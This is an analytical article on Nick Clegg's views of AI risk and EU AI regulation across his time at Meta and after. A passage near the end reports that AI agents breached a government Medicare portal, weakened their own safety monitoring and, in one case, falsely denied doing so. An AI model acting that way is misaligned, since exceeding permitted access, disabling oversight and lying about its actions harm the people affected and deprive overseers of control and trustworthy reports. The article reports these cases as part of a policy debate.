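# Nick Clegg on AI risk and AI regulation, at Meta and after

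## Clegg's role at Meta and the European AI rules he criticised

Sir Nick Clegg, a former deputy prime minister of the United Kingdom, led public policy at Meta, the American company behind Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, until January 2025. While there, he became one of the technology industry's most prominent voices on artificial intelligence. In 2023 he dismissed warnings that AI might wipe out humanity and called for common standards across countries. From 2024 he criticised European AI rules for holding Europe back, and he has continued to do so since leaving Meta. How much weight his statements deserve depends partly on whom he was speaking for and partly on what the European rules require.

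### From Brussels to Meta

Clegg worked at the European Commission, the EU's executive, which drafts its laws, and later sat for five years in the European Parliament, which amends and votes on them, according to the career outline that Thought Economics printed with an interview. He entered the UK Parliament in 2005, became leader of the Liberal Democrats in 2007, and was deputy prime minister in the coalition government of 2010 to 2015. He also wrote *How To Stop Brexit*, so his later complaints about Brussels did not come from a lifelong opponent of the EU.

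Clegg joined Facebook in 2018 and was already running its policy organisation worldwide when Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, made him president of global affairs in February 2022. Gulf News' *Meta's Nick Clegg promoted as Zuckerberg steps back from policy* reported that Zuckerberg and Sheryl Sandberg, then chief operating officer, would be less involved in policy decisions. Zuckerberg's announcement, which The National (2022) quoted, gave Clegg two tasks that bear directly on AI: dealing with governments as they considered new regulations, and making the public case for Meta's products. Former employees told Fortune (2022) that Zuckerberg wanted distance from thorny social and political issues and preferred to present himself as a technologist. That left Clegg to speak for the company on those issues.

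Penguin Random House's author page, *Nick Clegg*, describes him as Meta's "chief policy decision-maker" and its main contact with governments. It lists the suspension and later reinstatement of Donald Trump among his decisions. The page is promotional, but it fits what Zuckerberg wrote in 2022.

Clegg's public statements about AI between 2022 and January 2025 therefore count as Meta's position. They are weaker evidence of his private opinion, since an executive whose job was to make the company's case was unlikely to argue against it in a newspaper column. After Joel Kaplan succeeded him in January 2025, Clegg no longer spoke for Meta, so his later statements are a better guide to his own views.

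Nearly everything Clegg said about AI risk and regulation was connected to one part of Meta's business, its release of open-weight language models. A language model is, in practice, a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer adjusts during training until the model produces useful text. A developer can keep that file on its own servers and sell access to the model, or publish the file so that anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and modify it. Models published this way are called open-weight, and they include the Llama family, which Meta released while Clegg worked there. The developer cannot take back copies that people have already downloaded. Clegg and Meta call such models "open source", though many software developers keep that term for releases with fewer licence restrictions and more of the underlying code and data.

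### How the EU AI Act works

The Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The original design regulated uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Face-recognition software that sorts holiday photos might carry no duties at all, while similar software at a border post might carry many. The European Commission sorts AI systems into four classes:

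- **Unacceptable risk.** The Act bans these practices outright. Examples are certain kinds of social scoring and systems that detect employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons.
- **High risk.** This class covers listed uses in eight sensitive areas, among them education, employment and law enforcement, as well as AI that serves a safety function in products such as medical devices. Providers must manage risks, keep logs, control the quality of their data and allow for human oversight.
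- **Transparency risk.** Chatbots must tell people that they are dealing with a machine, and deepfakes need a label.
- **Minimal risk.** Everything else falls here, with no duties under the Act. When it prepared the proposal, the Commission estimated that this would be 85% of AI systems.

Large language models fitted this scheme badly because the same model can have many uses, from writing a poem to screening job applications. According to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council*, a scholarly note on the law, the first draft had no rules for such models, and legislators added them as generative AI spread. The final Act calls these models "general-purpose AI models" and regulates them separately from AI systems. A model becomes a system once someone adds further components, such as a user interface. For example, Llama is a model, while a chat assistant that Meta builds on it is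 a system.

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to the companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of its training content. According to the European Commission, these duties apply to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model falls into the Act's top tier.

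That top tier consists of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model belongs there if it has "high impact capabilities", and the law presumes that it does once its training has used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. A common rule of thumb gives a sense of the scale:

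training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Tokens are the word fragments a model is trained on. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup> = 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, just below the threshold. Doubling the parameters would put it well above. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) cited an estimate of tens of millions of euros for a training run of that size, and noted that only a handful of companies were developing such models.

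Computing power is a rough measure of how dangerous a model is. A company can calculate it before release, which makes the rule easy to apply, but can't tell from it what the model can do. The Act therefore lets the Commission place a model below the threshold in the top tier, using criteria such as its capabilities and number of users. The Commission can also change the threshold as hardware and algorithms improve.

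Providers in the top tier must notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model. They must test it, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the systemic risks they find. They must also protect it against theft and report serious incidents. This part of the law relates most closely to the fears Clegg dismissed in 2023.

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets out the penalties for model providers. The Commission may fine a provider that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of €100 billion, the maximum would be €3 billion. The Commission may also fine a provider that refuses it access to a model for an evaluation or gives it misleading information. The provider has a right to be heard first, and the EU's Court of Justice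 can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### What applies in December 2026

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties apply in stages. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing some of them, and an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026. The main dates are now as follows.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on unacceptable practices |
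| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission's enforcement powers over those providers; transparency duties for new AI systems |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material; machine-readable marking of AI output for older systems |
| 2 August 2027 | Model duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
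| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and policing (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |

The delay happened mainly because companies were supposed to prove that their high-risk systems met technical standards that European standards bodies had not finished writing. The law firm Cooley points out that the amendment left the duties for general-purpose models, and the Commission's powers to enforce them, on their original schedule. The delay therefore mostly helped companies that sell or use AI in areas such as recruitment or medical devices, and changed much less for companies regulated mainly as developers of large models.

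In one respect the amendment tightened supervision of companies like Meta. The AI Office, the Commission department that oversees the Act, now has sole authority over AI systems in very large online platforms, a legal category that includes Facebook and Instagram. With some exceptions, it also has sole authority over systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by another law firm, lists this among the eight changes that companies should prioritise. The AI Office can inspect a company's premises, order it to explain its systems, and impose daily penalties if it does not cooperate. Even so, a large company may find it simpler to deal with one supervisor than with 27 national ones.

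The European Commission can now demand information about an AI model, examine it, require its provider to reduce risks, and restrict or withdraw it from the European market. It presents these powers as a fallback for when technical discussions with a provider are not enough. The mildest is the power to request information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers took effect, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

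Clegg left Meta seven months before the first duties for general-purpose models applied, and nineteen months before anyone could enforce them. Anything he said as an executive about the effects of those duties was therefore a forecast, and he could not yet cite a model that they had kept out of Europe.

### The code of practice

The Act states its duties for models in general terms. Its requirement to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks does not specify which tests an engineer should run or when to stop a release. The code of practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, supplies that detail. Thirteen independent experts drew it up, as Reuters' *Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code of practice, Meta rebuffs guidelines* (2025) reported. More than 1,000 organisations and individuals contributed, including AI companies, academics, copyright holders and campaign groups.

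Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) describes complaints from some civil society groups that American technology companies had privileged access to the code's drafters. Many in European industry thought that both the code and the Act went too far.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* has three chapters. The transparency chapter contains a standard form for documenting a model, and the copyright chapter describes what a copyright policy should include. Both are open to all providers of general-purpose models. The safety and security chapter concerns only the top tier and explains how to identify and manage systemic risks. One of the risks it names is loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct or shut down an AI system.

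Signing is voluntary. A company that signs can show that it complies with the Act by following the code, which the Commission says will involve less paperwork and give more legal certainty than other routes. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. However, the 2026 amendment states that codes of practice do not create a "presumption of conformity", under which regulators assume that a company complies unless they find otherwise.

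A company that refuses to sign the code must still comply with the law. Under the Act's text, as reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, a top-tier provider that stays outside the code must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign six months after Clegg's departure.

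### Where the Act ends and GDPR begins

Many of Clegg's complaints about European AI rules concern the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) rather than the AI Act. GDPR has applied since 2018, well before generative AI became a consumer product. It governs what organisations may do with personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. By its own terms, the AI Act does not affect GDPR, apart from narrow exceptions such as the use of sensitive data to detect bias in AI systems.

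Suppose Meta wants to train a model on public Facebook posts by adults in the EU. Anyone can read these posts, but they are still personal data because they contain names, opinions and details of people's lives. Under GDPR, Meta needs a legal basis for using them. It could ask each user for consent. More realistically, it could claim a "legitimate interest" in training the model. It would then have to weigh that interest against its users' rights, tell users about the plan and give them a way to object. National data protection authorities enforce these rules. The Irish authority takes the lead on Meta, whose European headquarters are in Dublin, and can order the company to stop.

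The AI Act imposes a different set of duties on the same project. Meta would have to document the model, publish a summary of the training content and have a copyright policy. If the training run crossed the computing threshold, Meta would also have to test for systemic risks. The AI Office, rather than the Irish authority, would check this work. Meta could comply with either law and still breach the other. When a dispute over Facebook posts stalls a European product launch, the obstacle is GDPR, and postponing or even repealing the AI Act would not remove it.

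## His claim that fears of dangerous AI are exaggerated

Clegg set out his view of AI danger in July 2023, when Meta released Llama 2, a language model that anyone could download and use for free in research or business. He defended the release on BBC radio the next day and argued his case in the Financial Times the same month. His main claim, which he has repeated ever since, is that talk of AI threatening humanity is exaggerated and distracts from smaller, more familiar problems. He originally attached a condition to this claim, but mostly left it out later.

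### The argument of July 2023

Clegg's argument starts from how language models work. He told the BBC that they were "great gigantic auto-fill tools" with "no innate autonomous intelligence at all", as Taylor reported in *Meta top exec Nick Clegg says A.I. large language models are actually* (2023). A language model takes a piece of text and gives a probability to every token that could come next. After "she put the kettle on the", it might give "stove" 0.6 and "hob" 0.2. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

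The Irish Times' *Talk of AI dangers has 'run ahead of the technology'* quotes Clegg as saying that warnings of extinction mostly related to "models that don't currently exist", meaning AI that could act on its own, think for itself and reproduce itself. He said the models Meta was releasing fell far short of that and were in many ways "quite stupid", and he concluded that Meta could safely publish them. He added that 350 people had stress-tested Meta's models over several months, and that Llama 2 was safer than any other open-sourced model. The Irish Times left out the limit to open-sourced models, so in its version he claims that Llama 2 was safer than every other model on the internet, including the closed ones from OpenAI and Google.

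In the passage of his Financial Times article that Social Media Today quoted, Clegg wrote that the most dystopian warnings assumed one or more technological leaps, while the debate was taking place "still in the foothills". If such advances became more plausible, they "may necessitate a different response". Until then, he argued, there was time for both the technology and its guardrails to develop, and he proposed some common standards for the meantime.

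These statements contain two arguments. In the Financial Times, Clegg treated danger as a matter of degree: current models were weak, but later ones might not be. The remark about auto-fill tools implies that a machine that predicts words cannot be intelligent. If that were true, no progress in language models would meet his condition.

The auto-fill argument is the weaker one. The fact that a model predicts the next word doesn't show how much work goes into the prediction. A person supplying the next line of a correct proof is also predicting text, but can only do it reliably by following the mathematics. Clegg was also wrong to call the models "vast textual databases". Meta reported that the largest Llama 2 model had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens. That is nearly 30 tokens per parameter, far too many for the model to have stored most of the text word for word.

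Clegg was right about how weak Llama 2 was. Its largest version had 70 billion parameters and trained on 2 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 8.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, about a twelfth of the 10<sup>25</sup> at which the EU AI Act now presumes systemic risk. But a year later Meta released Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The same calculation gives about 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, well over the threshold, so an assurance based on Llama 2's weakness could not cover its successors.

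### Wendy Hall's objection to the release

Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who co-chaired the UK government's AI review, said that nobody could regulate Meta's model, and that releasing it was like giving people "a template to build a nuclear bomb". Clegg called this "complete hyperbole". He told the BBC that developers were already open-sourcing their models all the time, so companies did not face a choice about whether to do so.

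Hall's comparison was too strong as a description of Llama 2. Her point about control is harder to dismiss, because nobody can recall an open-weight model, however capable it is. Clegg replied, in effect, that another release adds little danger if similar models are already in circulation. That is a fair point about an average model, but it works less well for one that is better than any other model people can download.

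Clegg also defended openness on the grounds that outsiders who can examine a model find faults its developer missed, an argument that did not depend on the models being stupid. His example in the Financial Times was BlenderBot 2, an earlier Meta chatbot. Researchers found that they could trick it into remembering misinformation, and Meta made BlenderBot 3 more resistant. He repeated the argument in a talk at Chatham House, the London policy institute, in September 2024. According to Chatham House's transcript, *Can Democracy Survive the Pace of Technology?*, he said that people had downloaded versions of Llama around 350 million times, and that participants in a Las Vegas hackathon had tried to find holes in it. He argued that the same kind of openness had made cybersecurity and encryption stronger.

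The comparison with cybersecurity has limits. When someone finds a flaw in open-source encryption software, its users install the corrected version because they want to be safe, but someone who wants to misuse a language model has no reason to replace a vulnerable copy with a safer one. Outside scrutiny therefore improves the next model and helps honest users, but does little about the copies people already have.

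### From "moral panic" to "nonsense"

In November 2023 the UK government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, which Clegg attended for Meta. Shortly beforehand, he told a London audience that there was a "Dutch auction" around AI risks, with people trying to outdo each other's predictions. He compared the mood to past "moral panics" over radio, the bicycle, video games and the internet, as Hogg reported in *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears* (2023). He also recalled predictions from a decade earlier that automated vehicles would have replaced truck drivers by then, but the United States was short of drivers.

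This argument from track record has some force. People do tend to overestimate how quickly a new technology will disrupt their lives, and the truck drivers are a good example. But Clegg listed only fears that had come to little. Nuclear weapons, Hall's comparison, would not have fitted on his list. Several of the people warning about AI had also helped to create it, whereas the engineers who built bicycles gave no such warnings.

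One of them was Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, who had left Google that year. He was responding to Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, rather than to Clegg. Ng had suggested that many large companies might be issuing warnings because they would find it convenient not to have to compete with open-source models. Hinton replied that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the existential threat. That is a good answer for Hinton himself, who gave up a position in the industry, but it does not clear executives who stayed. The charge was still current in autumn 2026, when Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, called extinction a story that the AI industry itself had imposed. But a self-interested warning can still be true, and a test of motives would count against Clegg as well as the companies that kept their models closed, since Meta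 had commercial reasons for releasing Llama.

Clegg thought the Bletchley summit had done harm. At Chatham House he recalled telling Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, that two days of coverage of AI's terrors would leave an ordinary voter, whom he called "Mrs Miggins", more frightened than before. In the same answer he conceded that a "distant apocalypse" might happen, but he said the technology was much more stupid and rudimentary than people thought, and that language models were still "guessing machines". He was frustrated that people could not resist attributing human and even demonic powers to machines.

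Clegg no longer made this concession when he spoke in Dublin in December 2024. The Irish Times reported him as saying that the public debate had lost time by "dwelling on largely nonsensical fears". But in the same conversation he compared AI to the internet and called it "a total rewiring of the very fundamentals".

By October 2025 Clegg no longer spoke for Meta and was publicly casting doubt on superintelligence, which Mark Zuckerberg had set up a laboratory to pursue that year. Clegg told the broadcaster CNBC that there were "certain limits" to probabilistic AI, so it might not turn out "quite as all singing and all dancing as people suggest". In the same interview, carried in Newsio's *Chance of AI market correction is 'pretty high'*, he said society would take up AI more slowly than technologists expected, as desktop computers had taken 20 years to reach everyone after they became feasible.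 Slow adoption would give society more time to adapt, but it is less reassuring about loss of control, because a laboratory can put a powerful model to work on its own computers long before most people have used it.

The warnings grew louder in September 2026, when a whistleblower from Anthropic, a leading AI company, said that AI could "kill us all" by 2030. *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were among those calling for a slowdown on safety grounds. The US president, the Chinese authorities and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed the fears. Supporters of open-weight models were much less keen on a slowdown than companies with closed models.

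Clegg sided with the sceptics. On 29 October, Lester (2026) reported in *AI warnings by tech leaders are 'apocalyptic hyperbole', says Sir Nick Clegg* that he had also called it "just nonsense" that AI would evolve into a Terminator-style robot that would "zap us all". That scenario is easier to dismiss than the more serious warnings about loss of control, which require only software that pursues the wrong aim and that people cannot stop. But Clegg applied the phrase "apocalyptic hyperbole" to tech leaders' warnings more broadly, showing little of the caution of 2023.

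Political opinion in Britain was moving the other way. In early December Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, suggested that he was worried about human extinction. Days earlier Andy Burnham, the prime minister, had told MPs about a warning that AI could advance beyond human control, as Lynch reported in *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction* (2026). A minister's worry makes it harder to call such fears a "moral panic", though it is not evidence about the technology. Three years earlier Clegg had urged a prime minister to talk more about AI's benefits.

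### What held up

Clegg made his best-supported claim at Chatham House, where he said it was striking how little effect AI had had "at a systemic level" on the 2024 elections held by then, including those in India, Indonesia, the UK and France. Campaigns had used AI. Imran Khan, the former prime minister of Pakistan, had communicated from prison through an AI avatar. But Clegg did not think anyone had found AI playing a systemic role in any result, and he cited an MIT review that had reached the same conclusion that week. He was speaking before the US presidential election, and he said the finding could change "overnight" and almost certainly would as the technology evolved.

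He also argued that AI can reduce some of the harms people associate with it. He said that hate speech as a share of what people saw on Facebook had fallen by more than half in two or three years, to about 0.02%, and he credited the entire drop to better AI. These were Meta's own numbers, although he said that auditors had checked them. Even a low percentage can mean a great many posts on a service of Facebook's size.

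In Dublin, Clegg said that some harms did deserve attention, namely misinformation, disinformation, synthetic content and explicit material. The EU has since banned some of the AI systems that produce explicit material. He was right to insist on such harms, but they mostly result from people misusing AI, so they are little evidence of whether AI might one day act against people's wishes.

### The condition of 2023 and the events of 2026

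Of Clegg's remarks, the phrase "quite stupid" has held up least well. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's AI model, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day. Clegg's description of Llama 2 remains fair, because that model was much weaker. But the proof refutes the idea that a system that produces text one token at a time must be merely guessing.

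Alpöge guided much of the work, so the proof is better evidence of ability than of independence. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) provides more direct evidence about independence. In October 2026 the company's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. In 2023 Clegg had said that AI with "autonomy and agency" did not exist. These agents have a limited form of it, because they decide how to do a task but people still choose the task. They do not reproduce themselves, although they now do part of the work of building their successors.

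Some agents have also gone beyond what people asked of them. By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June one of them breached an Australian government portal for Medicare data. On 20 October the company described two more cases, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported that the company thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. Nobody has shown that any of these agents was pursuing a plan of its own, and Australia's prime minister called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor. Still, weakened monitoring and a false denial are small examples of the behaviour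 that worries people who fear loss of control, and these cases were public before Clegg spoke of "apocalyptic hyperbole".

By any ordinary reading, the condition in the Financial Times article has been met. Clegg had written only of advances becoming "more plausible", a low bar, and AI that proves famous conjectures and does hours of research alone is well past the early stages. His belief that there was time for guardrails was partly right. Some did arrive, including the EU's duties for general-purpose models, but the Commission could not enforce those duties until August 2026, when the agents were already misbehaving.

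*Nick Clegg says AI labs can't keep marking their own homework* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in September 2026 he did call for baseline standards of testing, transparency and accountability for every laboratory. His reasons were a public backlash against AI and what he called its "power paradox", meaning that AI empowers individuals but is so expensive to build that it concentrates power in a few hands. He did not say that the models had become more dangerous, which he had given in 2023 as a reason for a different response.

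PBS News' *What to know about recent dire AI predictions and calls for safeguards* (2026) describes a long-running debate about extinction that the new warnings had revived, and the events of 2026 have not settled it. To destroy humanity, an AI system would need skill and some independence, but it would also have to pursue aims that conflict with human survival, gain the means to act on them on a vast scale, and defeat people's attempts to stop it. The proof and the research agents are evidence of skill and limited independence. The misbehaviour cases show that companies do not fully control their agents, but the harm so far has been small. On this evidence, Clegg could reasonably call the prediction of extinction unproven. To call it nonsense, he would need an argument that one of those further steps cannot happen. His main argument from principle is that machines that guess the next word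 are limited, and the Riemann proof has weakened that argument most.

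## From calls for common standards to criticism of the EU AI Act

In 2023 Clegg asked AI companies to explain their systems, test them and agree on common standards. By September 2026 he was calling the EU AI Act a "dog's dinner", while insisting that companies could no longer be left to check themselves. He never opposed regulation as such. His complaints about Europe covered the AI Act, GDPR and the unfinished single market, which is meant to let companies sell in every member state under common rules.

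### The standards he proposed in 2023

Most of what Clegg proposed in his July 2023 Financial Times article was voluntary, so companies would have faced no penalty for not doing it. In the passages that Social Media Today quoted, he pointed to 22 "system cards" that Meta had published, which explain in plain language how the AI behind a product works. The cards covered how Facebook and Instagram rank and recommend posts, which is a different technology from Llama. Clegg wanted other developers to be similarly open, to stress-test their models, and to join the Partnership on AI, which Meta had founded with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM.

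Clegg also expected governments to write rules. Digital Watch's *Meta's global policy chief warns governments against 'fragmented' laws around AI* reported that he wanted an international agency to guide AI regulation, and that Meta was encouraging companies to set their own guidelines while governments worked on the official ones. Such an agency would not necessarily have the power to enforce regulation. At the Concordia summit the same year, he spoke about clear industry-wide standards for transparency and accountability and the need for countries to agree on them, according to Concordia's *A Conversation with Sir Nick Clegg, President of Global Affairs of Meta*.

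Clegg came closest to asking for a binding rule at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024, when he discussed invisible watermarks, which are patterns in AI-generated images that software can detect but people cannot see. Krupa and Hersey (2024), in *AI watermarking 'most urgent task' for regulators, Meta's Clegg warns*, reported that he gave global regulation on watermarking top priority and said he would "force the pace" on common standards if he were still a politician. In his own account of the meeting, *On AI, Progress and Vigilance Can Go Hand in Hand* (2024), he was vaguer, calling for industry, governments and civil society to collaborate on standards.

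The EU AI Act now requires providers to mark AI output in a machine-readable way, which is much of what Clegg wanted at Davos. But he had changed his mind before the requirement took effect. After leaving Meta, he told Thought Economics that watermarking all AI-generated content was "not going to happen" because there would be too much of it, and suggested labelling authentic material instead.

### What he said during the negotiations

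None of these early remarks criticised the AI Act, although legislators spent 2023 negotiating its rules for general-purpose models. According to Constantin, Clegg said in September 2026 that lawmakers had retrofitted the bill when generative AI took off instead of pausing to ask whether they needed a different law. He also said he had warned members of the European Parliament at the time.

That is hard to check. *Byte by byte* (2023), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, points out that members of the Parliament, unlike the Commission, do not have to answer freedom of information requests about their meetings. The group did obtain lobbying papers from the Swedish government, including a 134-page document that Meta had sent to member states. Three columns set out the positions of the Commission, the Parliament and the Council, which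 represents national governments. The negotiators' own version would have a fourth column for the agreed text. Meta used that column to suggest wording for dozens of articles and sub-articles, with reasons.

So the company Clegg represented was seeking detailed amendments to the bill. He may still have argued privately for a pause while his staff prepared for the law to go ahead, as any competent lobbying operation would.

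His description of the law's history is broadly right, since the Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. But according to Corporate Europe Observatory, the Parliament was already debating general-purpose AI in the summer of 2022, several months before ChatGPT came out. In March 2023 the two members leading the Parliament's work proposed to classify systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. After heavy lobbying by technology companies, the Parliament settled in June on separate, lighter duties. Some of the late additions that Clegg objects to were therefore concessions to his own industry.

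### The turn to Europe in 2024

Clegg's first complaints about the finished law were mild. In April 2024 he told an audience in London that regulators were relying on "a rather crude rule of thumb" when they demanded more disclosure about models above a certain size. His reason, quoted in City AM's *Meta president Nick Clegg says AI can't be kept*, was that smaller models adapted to a particular purpose might one day deserve more scrutiny than large ones. He had a point, and the Act partly allows for it, since computing power is not its only test.

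In June, at a conference of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, he complained that regulators tended to treat passing a law as a success in itself. According to the IAPP, he said the real test of the AI Act would be its content, whether officials applied it to the technology as it really was, and whether it could work evenly across the world. Bertuzzi (2024), in *Avoid AI regulatory fragmentation, Meta urges EU and global policymakers*, reported that he urged the EU to keep enforcement in line with international arrangements. He was asking for care in applying the Act and did not call for its repeal. He also said he was encouraged that regulators had reacted faster to AI than to social media, which is in tension with his later view that they should have paused.

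Three weeks later, in an article for The Irish Times, he complained more broadly that the EU had adopted 77 new pieces of digital legislation since 2019 yet had failed to complete the digital single market. A start-up in Amsterdam, he wrote, still had to deal with 27 different intellectual property laws, as well as various licensing rules and data protection authorities, before it could operate across the continent. He mentioned GDPR and the AI Act only in passing, as examples of Europe's pioneering role in regulation. The figure of 77 is weaker evidence than it looks, because one European law can replace 27 national ones, which is what he was asking for.

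At Chatham House in September, Clegg criticised GDPR, not the AI Act. He said the EU seemed to be moving towards "the most perverse decision, or set of decisions", by stopping companies from training models on Europeans' public data. In Chatham House's transcript, he argues that models have to learn from European data to understand European languages, history and landmarks, and that Europe would otherwise depend on "hand me down" models from California. He added that the UK was still basically under the same legislation and could take "a more nimble approach" if it wanted to. If the UK could do that under the same legislation, the obstacle was more how regulators interpreted GDPR than the law itself.

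Clegg criticized the Act itself in Dublin that December. He said Europe was in danger of becoming a "museum continent", and The Irish Times quoted him as accusing regulators of "fighting yesterday's battles" and trying to "micromanage a technology" that was changing very fast. He still called regulation necessary. He also attributed Europe's weakness to a lack of means to build the expensive infrastructure a foundation model requires, a problem unrelated to regulation. He said Europe would have to rely on "the generosity of strangers", by which he meant open-source models such as Llama.

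A month later, in his last weeks at Meta, Clegg said at Davos that Europe should not even try to compete with the United States on foundation models, but should aim to overtake its competitors in putting AI to use, according to Hersey (2025) in *EU should focus on leapfrogging US in AI deployment*.

### After Meta

Clegg supported regulation more explicitly after he left Meta. He told Thought Economics that Donald Trump and Silicon Valley shared a "ludicrous" view that all regulation constrains innovation. He said that companies "should be required to be much more open" about how they train their models, and that regulators should insist on simple controls that let users wipe an AI agent's memory or switch it off. He hoped that the US, India and Europe would agree on basic guardrails. Under his leadership, Meta had taken a narrower view of disclosure. Corporate Europe Observatory found that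 when the European Parliament proposed that developers summarise the copyrighted material in their training data, Meta replied that the AI Act was "not the right place to regulate copyright".

Clegg's position on copyright stayed close to the industry's. In May 2025, UK legislators were considering whether developers should have to ask permission before training on copyrighted work. Clegg said such a rule would "basically kill the AI industry in this country overnight" and that he did not see how anyone could ask every rights holder first, according to The Decoder's *Nick Clegg says a mandatory AI training opt-in would kill*.

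### The HumanX talk of September 2026

Clegg combined his two lines of argument on 24 September 2026 at HumanX, an AI conference in Amsterdam, in a session titled *Europe, Sovereignty, and the AI Race*. He was by then a general partner at Hiro Capital, a venture capital firm. Hadas Gold of CNN asked him about reports that Mark Zuckerberg had resisted an independent standards body for AI, modelled on FINRA, which oversees brokers in the United States. Clegg replied that he no longer spoke for Meta and had not followed those comments.

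Clegg was clear, though, that voluntary action by the laboratories was "not going to work". Constantin reports him saying that the idea of "marking your own homework for the next 10, 20 years" would not survive. He described an "almost pitchfork rebellion" against AI, most visible in the cancellation of many American data centre projects, and expected it to get worse without baseline standards for every laboratory.

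He had used the homework phrase two years earlier to make nearly the opposite point. At Chatham House, he said that Meta was "not just marking our own homework" on harmful content, because he thought the accountancy firm EY audited Meta's figures. At the time, he considered an audit Meta had arranged sufficient, at least for social media.

Clegg added at HumanX that baseline standards did not necessarily mean testing before release. But testing after release offers the least protection for open-weight models, the kind he promoted at Meta, because nobody can recall them if the tests go badly. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that two days before Clegg's talk, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and for a possible international oversight body. Clegg had suggested an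 international agency himself in 2023.

He then called the AI Act a dog's dinner because, he said, lawmakers had tried to add new parts to it "like sort of building a plane while it's flying". He thought it could put European AI companies at a significant disadvantage. He also complained that 27 national authorities, and 17 in Germany alone, were applying GDPR to a technology it was not written for. He advised Europe to skip the race in large language models and concentrate on applications and "world models", AI systems that learn how the physical world behaves. He thought Europe had enough talent and that its real problems were capital and a fragmented market.

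Clegg's demand for baseline standards is hard to reconcile with his criticism of the Act. The parts lawmakers added late are the documentation and testing duties for model developers, which the Commission gained the power to enforce seven weeks before he spoke. If the EU had kept to its 2021 design, it would have had no such standards for the laboratories he wanted to hold to account. A separate law might have been tidier, as he suggested, but it would probably have arrived later.

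Clegg does not appear to have commented publicly on the code of practice. His view of it would help show whether he objects to what the EU asks of model developers or mainly to how it wrote the law.

### Do the rules hold European AI back?

The AI Act cannot by itself have caused the gap that Clegg described in 2024, because its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 and those for high-risk uses have still not begun. Clegg himself wrote in The Irish Times that none of Europe's 50 largest companies was less than 30 years old. That shortage of large new companies began long before GDPR applied in 2018.

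A law can do damage before it applies if investors expect it to be costly. In 2023, 150 European companies signed an open letter warning that the rules for foundation models would bring disproportionate compliance costs and liability risks. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised the start-up Mistral, was one of the letter's initiators. He wrote that the provisions "de facto" prohibited European language models, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Social Europe reported that Mistral and the German start-up Aleph Alpha also pressed their governments to oppose the rules. The Next Web's *'Europe is not the US'* (2025) reported that Sweden's prime minister, the head of Bosch and a lobby group whose members include Meta were still asking for a delay a month before the duties began.

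The people who gave these warnings knew the business and stood to gain from lighter rules. The prediction of a prohibition was wrong, at least for the law that finally passed, since Mistral kept operating and signed the code of practice in 2025. The law could still have a smaller effect, such as leading an investor to choose California over Paris, but that would be much harder to detect.

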